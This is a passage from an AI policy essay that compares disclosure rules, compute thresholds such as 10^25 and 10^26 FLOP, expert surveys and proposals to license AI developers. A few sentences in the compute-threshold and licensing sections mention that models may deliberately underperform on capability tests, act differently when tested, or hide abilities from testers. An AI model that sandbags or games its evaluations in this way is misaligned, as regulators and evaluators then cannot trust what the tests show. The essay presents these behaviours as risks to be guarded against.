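Two more goals would make the records useful. One is to show them to authorities in full and to the public in redacted form, and the other is to let courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. The last three goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and a duty to report serious incidents.

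Without such duties, companies have a reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning businesses that an engineer's email about a design flaw can sway a jury, and they cite a case in which Ford's internal communications counted against it. If every developer has to keep records, leaving dangers unrecorded is no longer the safe choice, and a company whose records compare badly with its competitors' has a reason to improve.

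They also counted how far seven jurisdictions had gone by February 2025. The table adds up their ratings.

| Jurisdiction | Met | Partly met | Only proposed, in whole or part | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
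| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Of the measures on the list, the American, British and Canadian governments each had only an AI safety institute in place. The count is out of date for the United States, because California has since passed a law on safety plans and incident reports. It also covers only which measures exist, not whether anyone has learned anything from them.

Bommasani and a partly different group of co-authors returned to the subject in the journal *Science* in July 2025, this time emphasising the need to gather evidence. In *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Bommasani said the aim was to avoid "being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". The group acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited scientific uncertainty, and this time disclosed authors'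 ties to companies. It also noted that standards of evidence differ between fields. Health officials look for randomised trials and economic policymakers accept forecasts, but AI has no settled standard yet.

The group made six proposals. Governments should encourage developers to test models before release and to let trusted outsiders test them. Testers should publish the conditions of their tests, including how much time and access they had, who paid them, and whether they were free to report bad results. Major companies should have to tell governments, and above all the public, more about their safety practices. Governments should collect reports of harm after release, perhaps modeled on an American law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and settle who must report what to whom. Researchers who test models in good faith should have legal protection, because companies' terms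 of service often forbid the attacks that a proper test requires. Governments should help scientists work out where they agree.

The remaining proposal is to strengthen defences outside AI, for example by securing software or involving the suppliers of materials needed for a biological weapon. These measures reduce dangers that exist without AI, so they are useful even if fears about AI turn out to be exaggerated. Advocates can therefore support them with less knowledge about AI than they would need to support a licensing rule.

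By mid-2025, both groups wanted outside testing, disclosure and incident reports. They still disagreed about computing power. Casper and colleagues defended using it to decide when process rules apply, while Bommasani's group warned against relying on it entirely. Neither group offered evidence that a licence would reduce the risk of catastrophe, so their work gives little help to a funder deciding whether to lobby for one.

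Casper and colleagues called the downside of registration practically negligible next to the risks, since at worst some companies would do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible for a register but less clear for a mandatory outside assessment, which takes time and money and may produce misleading results if the model behaves differently under test. Companies may also write their records mainly to protect themselves in court, and a legislature that has passed a disclosure law may decide that it has dealt with AI. Critics also complained that the rules were too burdensome, and Casper and colleagues replied that leading developers had already promised to do much of what the rules required. They responded to the fear that process rules would lead to heavier ones by saying that this would happen only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers.

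### What surveys of experts show

For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. They invited 92 people from universities, civil society and the companies themselves, chosen for their knowledge and availability, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated up to 50 statements from "strongly disagree" (−2) to "strongly agree" (2), and typically took 11 minutes.

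On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with each statement and 4.6% disagreed. Agreement reached 98% for several practices, including risk assessments before release, tests for dangerous capabilities and audits by third parties. Only 16.2% disagreed with the most disputed statement, that companies should avoid sudden jumps in capability. People who worked at the AI companies had a higher average agreement score (1.54) than people in civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16).

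These numbers sometimes impress people more than they should. The survey asked what companies should do, and someone may approve of audits but think that a law requiring them would create a market for cheap certificates. Respondents also didn't have to choose between practices or say what they would give up for them. The statement that companies should notify a state actor before deploying a system did involve the government, and its average of 0.9 was among the five lowest.

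Later surveys have addressed policy more directly. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), experts rated measures by how well they would reduce risk and whether they were technically feasible. Third-party audits and risk assessments before release ranked high, and the experts also valued protection for whistleblowers. They had less faith in measures that rely solely on a company's internal processes. These ratings are predictions. Developers had adopted several of the favoured practices by the time the report by Bengio and colleagues appeared, but it found little evidence of how well they worked.

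*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports a Delphi study from mid-2024, in which European policymakers, researchers and staff of nongovernmental organisations answered questions in two rounds and could reconsider after seeing the group's views. They agreed that regulation is more likely to stay useful if governments implement and enforce it well than if they get its technical details or scope right. They also thought the policies they most wanted, such as more participation by citizens, were less likely to happen. If they are right about enforcement, AI safety groups may be spending too much effort on the details of a rule and too little on the staff and budget of the agency that will apply it.

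The largest recent survey, a Delphi study in late 2025, asked 272 experts about 24 categories of AI risk over three rounds. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, a 2026 paper, draws on this study. A ranking of risks can help a legislature decide what to work on first, but it can't show which law would work.

### Two recommendations from AI Futures

AI Futures, a group that writes detailed scenarios of how advanced AI might develop, published *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Nick Marsh about what the US government should do in the next two or three years. Marsh traced the consequences of popular proposals through possible futures, and for many proposals he could not tell whether they would help or do harm. He was entirely comfortable with only a few specific policies, two of which the post sets out. Most of the AI Futures staff tentatively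 agreed with him.

Marsh's first recommendation is a joint select committee of Congress on AGI, which could last two years and have its own staff and the power to demand confidential information from AI companies. The second is a chip policy in two parts. The government would build a registry of where advanced AI chips are and who owns them, using its intelligence agencies abroad and its existing legal powers at home. It would also fund the development of equipment that lets a data centre run approved AI models but not train new ones, and test it on small data centres. Marsh thinks the best outcome is an agreement between the United States and China to slow down, and each would need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

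Both recommendations are mostly ways to gather information or prepare for later choices. Neither limits what a company may train or release now, though Marsh would later require new data centres to be ready for the equipment. A wrong prediction would therefore do less damage than it would in a licensing law.

He was much less sure about five other policies: very strong security for data centres, preparations to sabotage a rival's data centres, export controls on AI chips, export controls on the machines that make chips, and a single government AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Strong security, for example, makes theft by foreign spies less likely, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to see how far a company has got, which raises the chance of a secret and very rapid advance. Controls on chips deny China computing power, but they encourage smuggling and give China a reason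 to build its own industry, which would make an agreement harder to verify.

Marsh kept the chip register from Muehlhauser's 2023 list. But he was unsure whether two other measures Muehlhauser had welcomed, protecting models against theft and controlling chip exports, would do more good than harm. His conclusions depend on predictions about how the United States and China will behave, and no experiment has tested those predictions. A reader who thinks an agreement with China is impossible might reverse several of his conclusions.

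### What waiting would teach

Some open questions look answerable within about two years. Researchers could repeat the biology trial with current models, engineers could test whether Marsh's data-centre equipment works, and developers could test whether removing dangerous material from training data remains effective for the largest models. Researchers could also give the same model to several audit teams and see whether they reach the same conclusions. Bengio and colleagues report doubts about whether attempts to provoke bad behaviour give repeatable results. If the audit teams disagreed widely, a law that made release depend on passing an audit would look much less attractive, so its advocates have a good reason to wait for the result or pay for the study.

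Researchers can't easily find out what AI developers keep private, such as what data they used, what went wrong in training and how their internal tests turned out. Developers' best internal systems are also often more capable than anything the public can use. Some companies will volunteer information about all this, but they can choose to share only the flattering parts. Only a rule in force will show whether mandatory disclosure leads companies to improve their practices or just to have their lawyers write the documents. The same is true of whether staff will report violations, whether companies will move abroad, and whether an agency can enforce its rules against firms that pay far better than it does.

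Congress can learn something about which rules help by watching California, South Korea and the EU, without passing a law of its own. But the same few companies build most of the leading models and sell them in many countries, so there may be no similar companies that aren't subject to the rules to compare them with. A federal law that overrode California's would also end one of the few experiments under way.

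No experiment of this kind could measure the effect AI safety advocates care about most, a lower chance of catastrophe. Suppose a rule halved the yearly chance of a catastrophe, from 1% to 0.5%. The chance of avoiding one for ten years would be about 90% without the rule and 95% with it, so ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the rule had worked. Lawmakers would have to judge the rule by things they could see sooner, such as whether an auditor's report had ever delayed a release.

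## Compute thresholds: a number written into law

Before lawmakers can require AI developers to file reports, pass audits or apply for licences, they have to decide which models the law covers. A law covering every model would apply even to a student's homework project, and one covering "dangerous" models would leave officials and companies arguing about which ones are dangerous. Since 2023, American and European lawmakers have mostly used a compute threshold, so that the law covers models trained with more than a set amount of computation. The threshold is easy to apply, but the amount of computation has become a less reliable sign of danger as developers have found other ways to improve their models.

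### How a threshold works

The developer first estimates how many operations the training run will take. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 20,000 chips running for about half a year. A real run would take longer, because chips rarely reach their top speed.

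The developer then compares the estimate with the number in the law. In the EU AI Act, adopted in June 2024, that number is 10^25 FLOP. A company whose model exceeds it must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. But exceeding the number creates only a presumption of systemic risk. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a company may argue that its model exceptionally poses no such risk. Under *Recital 111*, the Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

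The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Trump has since revoked, set a higher general threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. Companies training models above either threshold had to tell the government about their training plans, security measures and safety test results.

Lawmakers have disagreed about which computing to count. The EU counts everything that improves a model before release, including generating artificial training data and *fine-tuning*, or further training on selected examples. Heim and Koessler would count only *pre-training*, the long first run in which a model learns from a huge body of data. They argued that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and that developers repeat it too often to measure each time. Under SB 1047, the vetoed California bill,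 a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning took more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

Training a leading model ties up thousands of expensive chips for months, so a company plans the computing in advance and knows the total early. Regulators can therefore require precautions while training is still under way. Nobody can test a model's abilities until at least part of the training is done, and such tests are easier to cheat on than a measure of computing, because a company can pick flattering ones and a model may deliberately underperform. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) pointed out that cloud companies that rent out chips by the hour can work out how much computing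 a customer has used without seeing the customer's data.

A high threshold also spares small developers, because large training runs are expensive. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that a training run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $10.4 million and one of 10^26 about $104 million. Heim and Koessler estimated $7 million and $70 million, but they assumed a low price for renting chips and left out salaries and earlier experiments. By either estimate, few universities or start-ups would reach 10^26.

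Companies also want to know whether a law applies to them. JOLT Digest's *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) makes the legal case for a sharp line, warning that a multi-part qualitative test would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. Regulators use simple numbers elsewhere too. The EU, for example, puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users, although a smaller platform might do more harm.

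The case for compute depends on several correlations. Models that take more computing to train tend to make fewer prediction errors, models with fewer errors tend to have more abilities, and models with more abilities can do more damage. Heim and Koessler accept that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, but they still think it is the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look.

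### Where 10^25 and 10^26 came from

Neither number came from a measurement of danger. In 2023 the most capable public model was OpenAI's GPT-4, and the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that its training had taken about a fifth of 10^26 FLOP. In *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security recounts a White House briefing he attended, where an official said the threshold was meant to leave out current models but probably catch the next generation.

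The EU put its threshold just below GPT-4. The European Commission says 10^25 was meant to capture the most advanced models, and in December 2023 it captured very few. Hacker (2023) could name only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini, and perhaps one or two others, and thought the threshold too high. So Europe wanted to examine the best existing models, while the White House wanted warning of the next ones. Each chose a round power of ten that suited its purpose in 2023.

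Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, objected that no government had justified choosing these numbers over larger or smaller ones. She was right that nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^25 or 10^26 operations. But a threshold can give officials early warning of new abilities without marking where danger begins, as long as it is close enough to the best models to catch the next ones and is updated as models advance.

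### How the number goes out of date

Better algorithms let developers reach the same performance with less computing. Suppose a capability, such as giving useful help with a complex cyberattack, takes 10^26 FLOP today. If efficiency improves threefold a year, the same capability will take 10^26 ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, three years from now. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will take 10^26 ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

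Nobody knows the exact rate of algorithmic progress. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly five to 14 months), which means it falls by a factor of about 2.8 a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research that puts the halving time at nine months, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. The table shows what several rates would mean for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today.

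| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed three years later | Years until it needs less than 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.9 |
| 2.5x | 6 × 10^24 | 2.5 |
| 3x | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 |
| 5.3x | 7 × 10^23 | 1.4 |
| 6x | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.3 |

After three years, the slowest and fastest rates in the estimated range give compute requirements that differ by a factor of about 25. Ho and colleagues also measured how well models predict text, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls at the same rate. Even so, a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to capability within a few years at every rate in the table.

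Computing also gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubles about every 2.1 years. With efficiency also improving threefold a year, a capability that cost $70 million in computing would cost about $1 million three years later. A threshold meant to spare small developers would then miss a small developer with a capability that only large developers could once build.

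Developers can also build on someone else's model through *distillation*, in which a smaller "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, by the law firm Fenwick, describes how a student might end up nearly as capable as its teacher while its own training stayed below 10^25 FLOP. It adds that the EU could still classify the student as high-risk on other evidence, such as test scores. The Commission has also tried to close this gap by changing what counts. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a company that distils a model above 10^23 FLOP has to include the computing used to train the original. This works only if the company knows that figure, and a developer that trains on a competitor's published answers usually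 doesn't.

The third problem is that developers now improve models heavily after pre-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of only one model, a small robotics model, whose fine-tuning had used more than about 14% as much compute as its pre-training. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Epoch later judged that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 from earlier that year. OpenAI had put more of its effort into training a smaller model further. GPT-5 was more capable, so a regulator who ranked the two by training compute would probably have put GPT-4.5 first.

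Finally, a model can do more if it uses extra computing when answering, for example by writing a hundred solutions to a problem and choosing the best. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the American, European and British approaches and found that none attached any duty to this use of computing. As an illustration rather than a measurement, he suggested that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that can spend more computing on each answer. Because the extra computing costs money with every use, it may matter more for a few valuable tasks, such as finding a flaw in a bank's software, than for mass fraud.

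### The dispute over what a threshold can do

Hooker wanted governments to stop relying on fixed thresholds for training compute. Much of her evidence came from small models beating large ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), easily outperformed BLOOM, which has 176 billion. She also argued that researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) pointed out that existing models were capable enough to be used for harm, yet all fell below the American threshold.

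BLOOM was two years older than the smaller Aya 23, so comparing them mostly shows how much training methods improved in between. That is a strong argument against leaving a threshold unchanged for years, but much weaker evidence that more computing doesn't produce a more capable model in any one year. Hooker ran the research arm of Cohere, a developer of AI models that such rules might affect, though her argument doesn't depend on who employed her.

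Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misunderstood what a threshold is for. They described it as an *initial filter* that picks out a small group of models. Regulators then require tests of those models before deciding what safeguards they need. A model that turns out to be harmless no longer needs the precautions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly concludes that compute is a reason to examine a model but not a way to decide what to do about it.

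Their defence also allows for Hooker's point about prediction, because if nobody can foresee what a larger model will do, regulators have a reason to examine the largest ones first. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Early versions could barely do arithmetic, and the ability appeared quite suddenly at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* added that the most capable language models had consistently taken the most compute to train. GPT-5 has since weakened that claim. The general pattern could still hold across the industry, but regulators can no longer assume that each new flagship model took more compute to train than the last.

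A compute threshold can also miss dangerous models altogether. According to Heim and Koessler, specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the computing that general-purpose models do. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists dangerous specialised models among the limits of regulating through compute. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a separate threshold for biology made sense, because data quality matters more there and the rule might cover far too many laboratories.

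How much these errors matter depends on what the law requires of developers above the threshold. If they only have to file a report, the developer of a harmless model does some needless paperwork. If they have to wait for a licence, the same mistake could delay a useful product by months. Neither law covers a dangerous model below the threshold, but the licensing law does more harm if officials assume that all models exempt from licensing are safe. An advocate therefore needs less evidence to support 10^26 in a disclosure rule than in a licensing law.

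### How many models are above the line

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated that by April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and two had taken more than 10^26. To forecast later numbers, they projected total spending on computing, estimated how much would go into training, and divided that among models of different sizes using the pattern from 2017 to 2023. For the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 (median 165) and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (median 81).

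These figures aren't a forecast of how many companies the laws will cover, because some models are available only in countries where the laws don't apply, one company may release several, and the database leaves out many less famous models. But the upward trend is hard to dispute. Clark predicted in 2024 that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and systems than it expected. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). Governments and experts had asked for an updated threshold, but the Commission hadn't committed to one.

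One answer is to set the threshold relative to the best current models. Kumar and Manning tried a threshold that includes every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. It would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a plausible range of six to 35. Hooker proposed a similar threshold that adjusts each year to the models released that year, together with an index that combines several measures of risk.

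A moving threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady, but under Kumar and Manning's version, a model that needed safety tests one year could fall outside the rule the next because a rival had built a larger one, even if it could still help someone attack a power grid. Companies might also struggle to know whether they were covered, since competitors often keep the size of their training runs secret.

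Heim and Koessler saw the same conflict. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, because dangerous abilities take less computing, but also a reason to raise it, because more small companies come under the rule. To settle this, lawmakers must decide whether to watch the most advanced models, whose abilities may be new, or every model that has reached a particular dangerous ability.

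### Counting companies or testing abilities instead

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the company instead of the model. A law might cover any firm that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A large developer would then be covered even if it split its work among several smaller models or improved them mainly after pre-training. Regulators could also look at what the firm does with unreleased systems, how it protects its research secrets and whether its staff can report problems.

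A company-based rule can miss a small firm that distils a dangerous model cheaply, and its spending threshold may go out of date too. The rule also covers large firms whose models are harmless, though those firms may have little to report.

American legislators have begun to combine the two approaches. California's 2025 law applies to developers of models above 10^26 FLOP and adds heavier duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the first training run, so it partly avoids the problem that GPT-5 exposed. Utah's HB 286, which failed in 2026, used the same two numbers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The revenue test spares small firms better than the compute threshold can, but a start-up with a very capable model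 has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million.

The White House has moved further away from compute thresholds. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for testing models' advanced cyber abilities. They would use it to decide which models count as a "covered frontier model". Testing abilities is closer to what officials worry about than measuring compute, but it detects only the dangers they have thought to test for. A company may also find it hard to predict whether its model will count as covered when the test is secret.

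Ansari would regulate how people use models, for instance by having the companies that run them monitor activity or cut off customers. He rated 20 such measures and judged that commercial providers already use the basic technology for 15. He found none adequate against a capable government running the models itself, and people who download an open model can use it without a provider. A second rater checked only seven of his ratings, so they are a rough guide.

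### The earlier limit on computer exports

The United States had already tried to control a fast-moving technology with a single number. During and after the Cold War, it restricted exports of powerful computers that could help other countries design weapons or break codes. Officials measured the computers' speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS, which is comparable to a chip's performance rather than the total computation used in a training run.

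The limit soon fell behind ordinary machines. In the early 1990s officials treated a computer above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer, and by 1994 they had raised that line to 1,500. In 1995 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four groups. For the third group, which included China, Russia and India, exporters needed a licence above the following levels:

| Decision | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) |
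|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in just over six years. Congress worried that presidents were relaxing the limit too easily, so in 1997 it required them to give 180 days' notice before raising the level at which exporters had to report planned sales. Congress later cut the notice period to 60 days.

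Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office, criticized both the decisions and the measure. In 1998 it found that a study by Stanford researchers, on which the 1995 change relied heavily, lacked evidence for its claim that such computers were too widely available to control, and had not assessed how countries of concern might use them for military purposes. In December 2000 it called the control system ineffective because buyers could link many computers, each below the limit, and because MTOPS was no longer a valid measure of what modern machines could do. In 2002 it again asked for a more thorough justification of the latest increase. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with another measure.

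The export case shows that officials can change a number often and still have a poor rule. Raising the limit kept ordinary computers out of the licensing system but didn't address machines that buyers linked together. Distillation raises a similar problem for AI rules, because the computing behind a model may be spread over several training runs at different companies.

The comparison has limits because the export rules were meant to keep powerful computers away from certain buyers, so they failed whenever a buyer found a way round them. An AI threshold that triggers reports can still be useful if it misses some models, as long as officials don't mistake a list of large models for a list of dangerous ones.

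### Why 10^26 is still in the bills of 2026

The 2023 order that introduced the 10^26 threshold is no longer in force, but the number appears in California's law, New York's law and Utah's failed bill. It is also in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026 described in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

When several laws share a compute threshold, a developer can make one calculation for all of them, and legislators don't have to defend a new figure. Choosing a figure can be awkward even for a lower threshold. In its guidance on which models count as general-purpose, the European Commission moved from 10^22 in the draft to 10^23 in the final version, within a single consultation.

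But 10^26 FLOP no longer picks out the same models it did in 2023. If the compute needed for a given level of ability has fallen threefold in each of the three years since the order, a model with the abilities officials wanted to hear about then might now take about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold. The biggest developers can also now pass 10^26 routinely. The threshold is therefore too high to catch every model with those abilities and is becoming too low to single out the few most advanced. It may still be a reasonable compromise, but its supporters would have to show that, because the original reason for choosing it no longer applies.

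This is not yet clear evidence of lock-in, because the drafters of 2026 were writing new bills and could have picked another number. They seem to have copied a familiar one, perhaps because arguing over a new one would have taken time they needed for the rest of the bill. Lock-in becomes more likely as more laws adopt 10^26, since a state that changed the number on its own would lose the advantage of a common standard. A federal threshold would be easier to keep uniform, but a mistake in it would apply nationwide.

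Someone lobbying for one of these bills can probably achieve more by improving its definitions than by changing the threshold by a factor of ten. An outdated threshold does less harm if the law counts computing done after pre-training, includes the teacher model's computing when a developer distils a model, and lets regulators add a smaller model whose tests show dangerous abilities.

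## Licensing AI developers, and the lighter rules passed instead

A compute threshold determines whether a law covers a company's model. The law must also set out the company's duties, and the strictest duty short of a ban is to get a licence. In 2023 senators from both parties and several of the largest AI companies wanted a licensing requirement. OpenAI campaigned openly for one, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, before the political mood in Washington turned against regulation. By December 2026 California, New York and Illinois had passed AI safety laws, but none requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

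### Who proposed licences

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked a Senate subcommittee for "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences (quoted in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*). Microsoft wanted licensing for the largest models and the data centres that run them.

That September Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework for a law. According to *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), an independent body would license companies that wanted to release advanced general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses. Applicants would have to describe their models, test them before release, manage risks and data properly, report incidents and submit to audits.

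Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, a group that included OpenAI researchers, developed the idea in more detail in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) and attached conditions. They thought licences were warranted only for the riskiest AI work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other regulation looked inadequate. They argued that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger, and that rules written too early might lock in the wrong requirements. They wanted governments to begin with safety standards, better tests and more information from companies. Their position was therefore closer to that of people who wanted to wait than the word "licensing" suggests.

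The Center for AI Policy, Green-Lowe's group, went further and wrote a bill. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) combined permits with monitoring of AI hardware, changes to liability law, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. According to the center, the 2025 version based the permits on audits by independent private firms and exempted any developer that spent less than $1 billion on training. Clark estimated in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP of training would cost $104 million. At that rate, $1 billion would buy a single training run of about 10^27 FLOP, so the bill would have covered far fewer companies than the state laws do.

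In *Model Legislation* (2025), the Center for AI Policy called its bill "something like the minimum set of policies" needed to protect humanity. It also offered to help any congressional office that wanted only a small piece of the bill, and said every step towards these policies was a step in the right direction. In the two-period model, the Center treated p as close to 1 for each part taken separately.

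### What each step requires people to know

If Congress passed a licensing law, a company with a new model would first need to know whether it had to apply for a licence, and at what stage. Anderljung and colleagues thought a licence for release might not be enough, because thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use new models internally, and some models never go on sale. They therefore considered a second licence for development. The break-ins of 2026 support their concern, because they happened during tests, which a release licence doesn't cover.

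The agency would also have to decide what counts as a new model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024), a study supported by Open Philanthropy, compared AI with medicines. Thousands of patients can take the same drug molecule, but anyone who fine-tunes an AI model or connects it to new tools may change what it can do. There is no settled rule for when the changed model needs its own licence.

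The company would then have to show that it had met the conditions. For a development licence, Anderljung and colleagues suggested security against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each training run. An inspector can check most of this without knowing whether the model is dangerous. For a release licence, the company would test whether the model had dangerous abilities, such as designing new biochemical weapons, and whether it reliably did what its developer or user intended. Outside experts would also examine the model. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that tests for dangerous abilities were at an early stage and that tests of control might be even harder.

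Blumenthal and Hawley wanted a single body to decide on licences, but Guha and colleagues pointed out that existing agencies already oversee many risky uses of AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for example, had approved 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024. A new agency would have to borrow such expertise or duplicate it, and would compete for engineers with the companies it regulates. Green-Lowe expected the Center's programme to cost the government $60 million a year, which would pay for 200 employees at $300,000 each. Carpenter and Ezell put the number of government bank examiners at more than 60,000, but an AI agency would have only a few companies to watch, so 200 people might be enough if they were very good.

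Those 200 people would need a standard. Anderljung and colleagues sketched four possible results:

- A model very unlikely to pose severe risks, even after later improvements, would face no extra restrictions.
- A model that showed no severe risk but left real doubt would go out under close monitoring, perhaps for 12 months.
- A model with some dangerous uses would need safeguards, such as identity checks on customers.
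- A model with severe risks that nobody could reduce with enough confidence would stay unreleased.

An official could apply this scheme only after someone had decided how likely and how large a harm has to be to count as severe. Bengio and colleagues found that AI companies mostly haven't set such numerical thresholds for themselves.

The agency has to keep monitoring a model after approving it. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a short new risk assessment every three months or so and another before any large update. Guha and colleagues asked which updates should require a new licence. The FDA has begun to let makers of AI devices describe planned updates in advance so that the first approval covers them. This is harder to do for a general-purpose model, because users keep finding abilities that its developer didn't foresee. Even long-established agencies struggle with monitoring. Carpenter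 and Ezell cite a study of the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had met only 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up research.

The last step is withdrawal, which requires evidence that a model already in use is dangerous. The agency can order a company to switch off a model running on its own computers, but it can't recall weights that people have downloaded. Courts may also ask when a developer acquires a legal interest in its model that the government can't take away without fair procedure. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), a licensing law would have to define that point clearly. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that developers should avoid uses in which a sudden shutdown would itself be dangerous. A hospital relying on a model to sort emergency calls would be an example.

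### The test and its two errors

A release licence needs, above all, a test that reliably separates safe models from dangerous ones. Engineers can design realistic crash tests because they know how people use cars. Guha and colleagues doubted that regulators could design a similar test for general-purpose models, because nobody knows all of a model's uses when its training ends.

An agency with an imperfect test will sometimes approve a dangerous model and sometimes block a safe one, depriving the public of its benefits. Suppose 100 models a year come up for approval and two are dangerous. A test that catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones would block, on average, about ten safe models and 1.8 dangerous ones a year. About five in six of the blocked models would be safe, and one dangerous model would be approved every five years.

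A stricter pass mark might catch 99% of the dangerous models and fail 30% of the safe ones. One dangerous model would then get through every 50 years, and the agency would block about 29 safe ones every year. That is probably a good trade if a dangerous model would kill a million people, but probably not if it would cause a wave of fraud. If a new model would earn its developer $1 billion a month, a needless three-month delay would cost $3 billion, three times what Green-Lowe expected the whole industry to pay in a year.

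Nobody knows what the 90% in this example should be for the worst dangers. To measure how often a test misses dangerous models, researchers have to run it on models they already know are dangerous, and they have hardly any that could cause catastrophic harm. They can train a model to hide an ability and see whether testers find it, but a model that became dangerous by accident might behave differently. Carpenter and Ezell pointed out that testers also tend to look for scenarios they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, officials ran stress tests on financial institutions but didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

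Review also takes time. Guha and colleagues cite research in which the FDA typically took 10.1 months to review a standard drug application in 2018, down from 2.8 years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, perhaps partly because the agency now accepts less evidence. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 within a year of each other, so a ten-month review of a model might end after its successor was ready.

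### Whether anyone could enforce it

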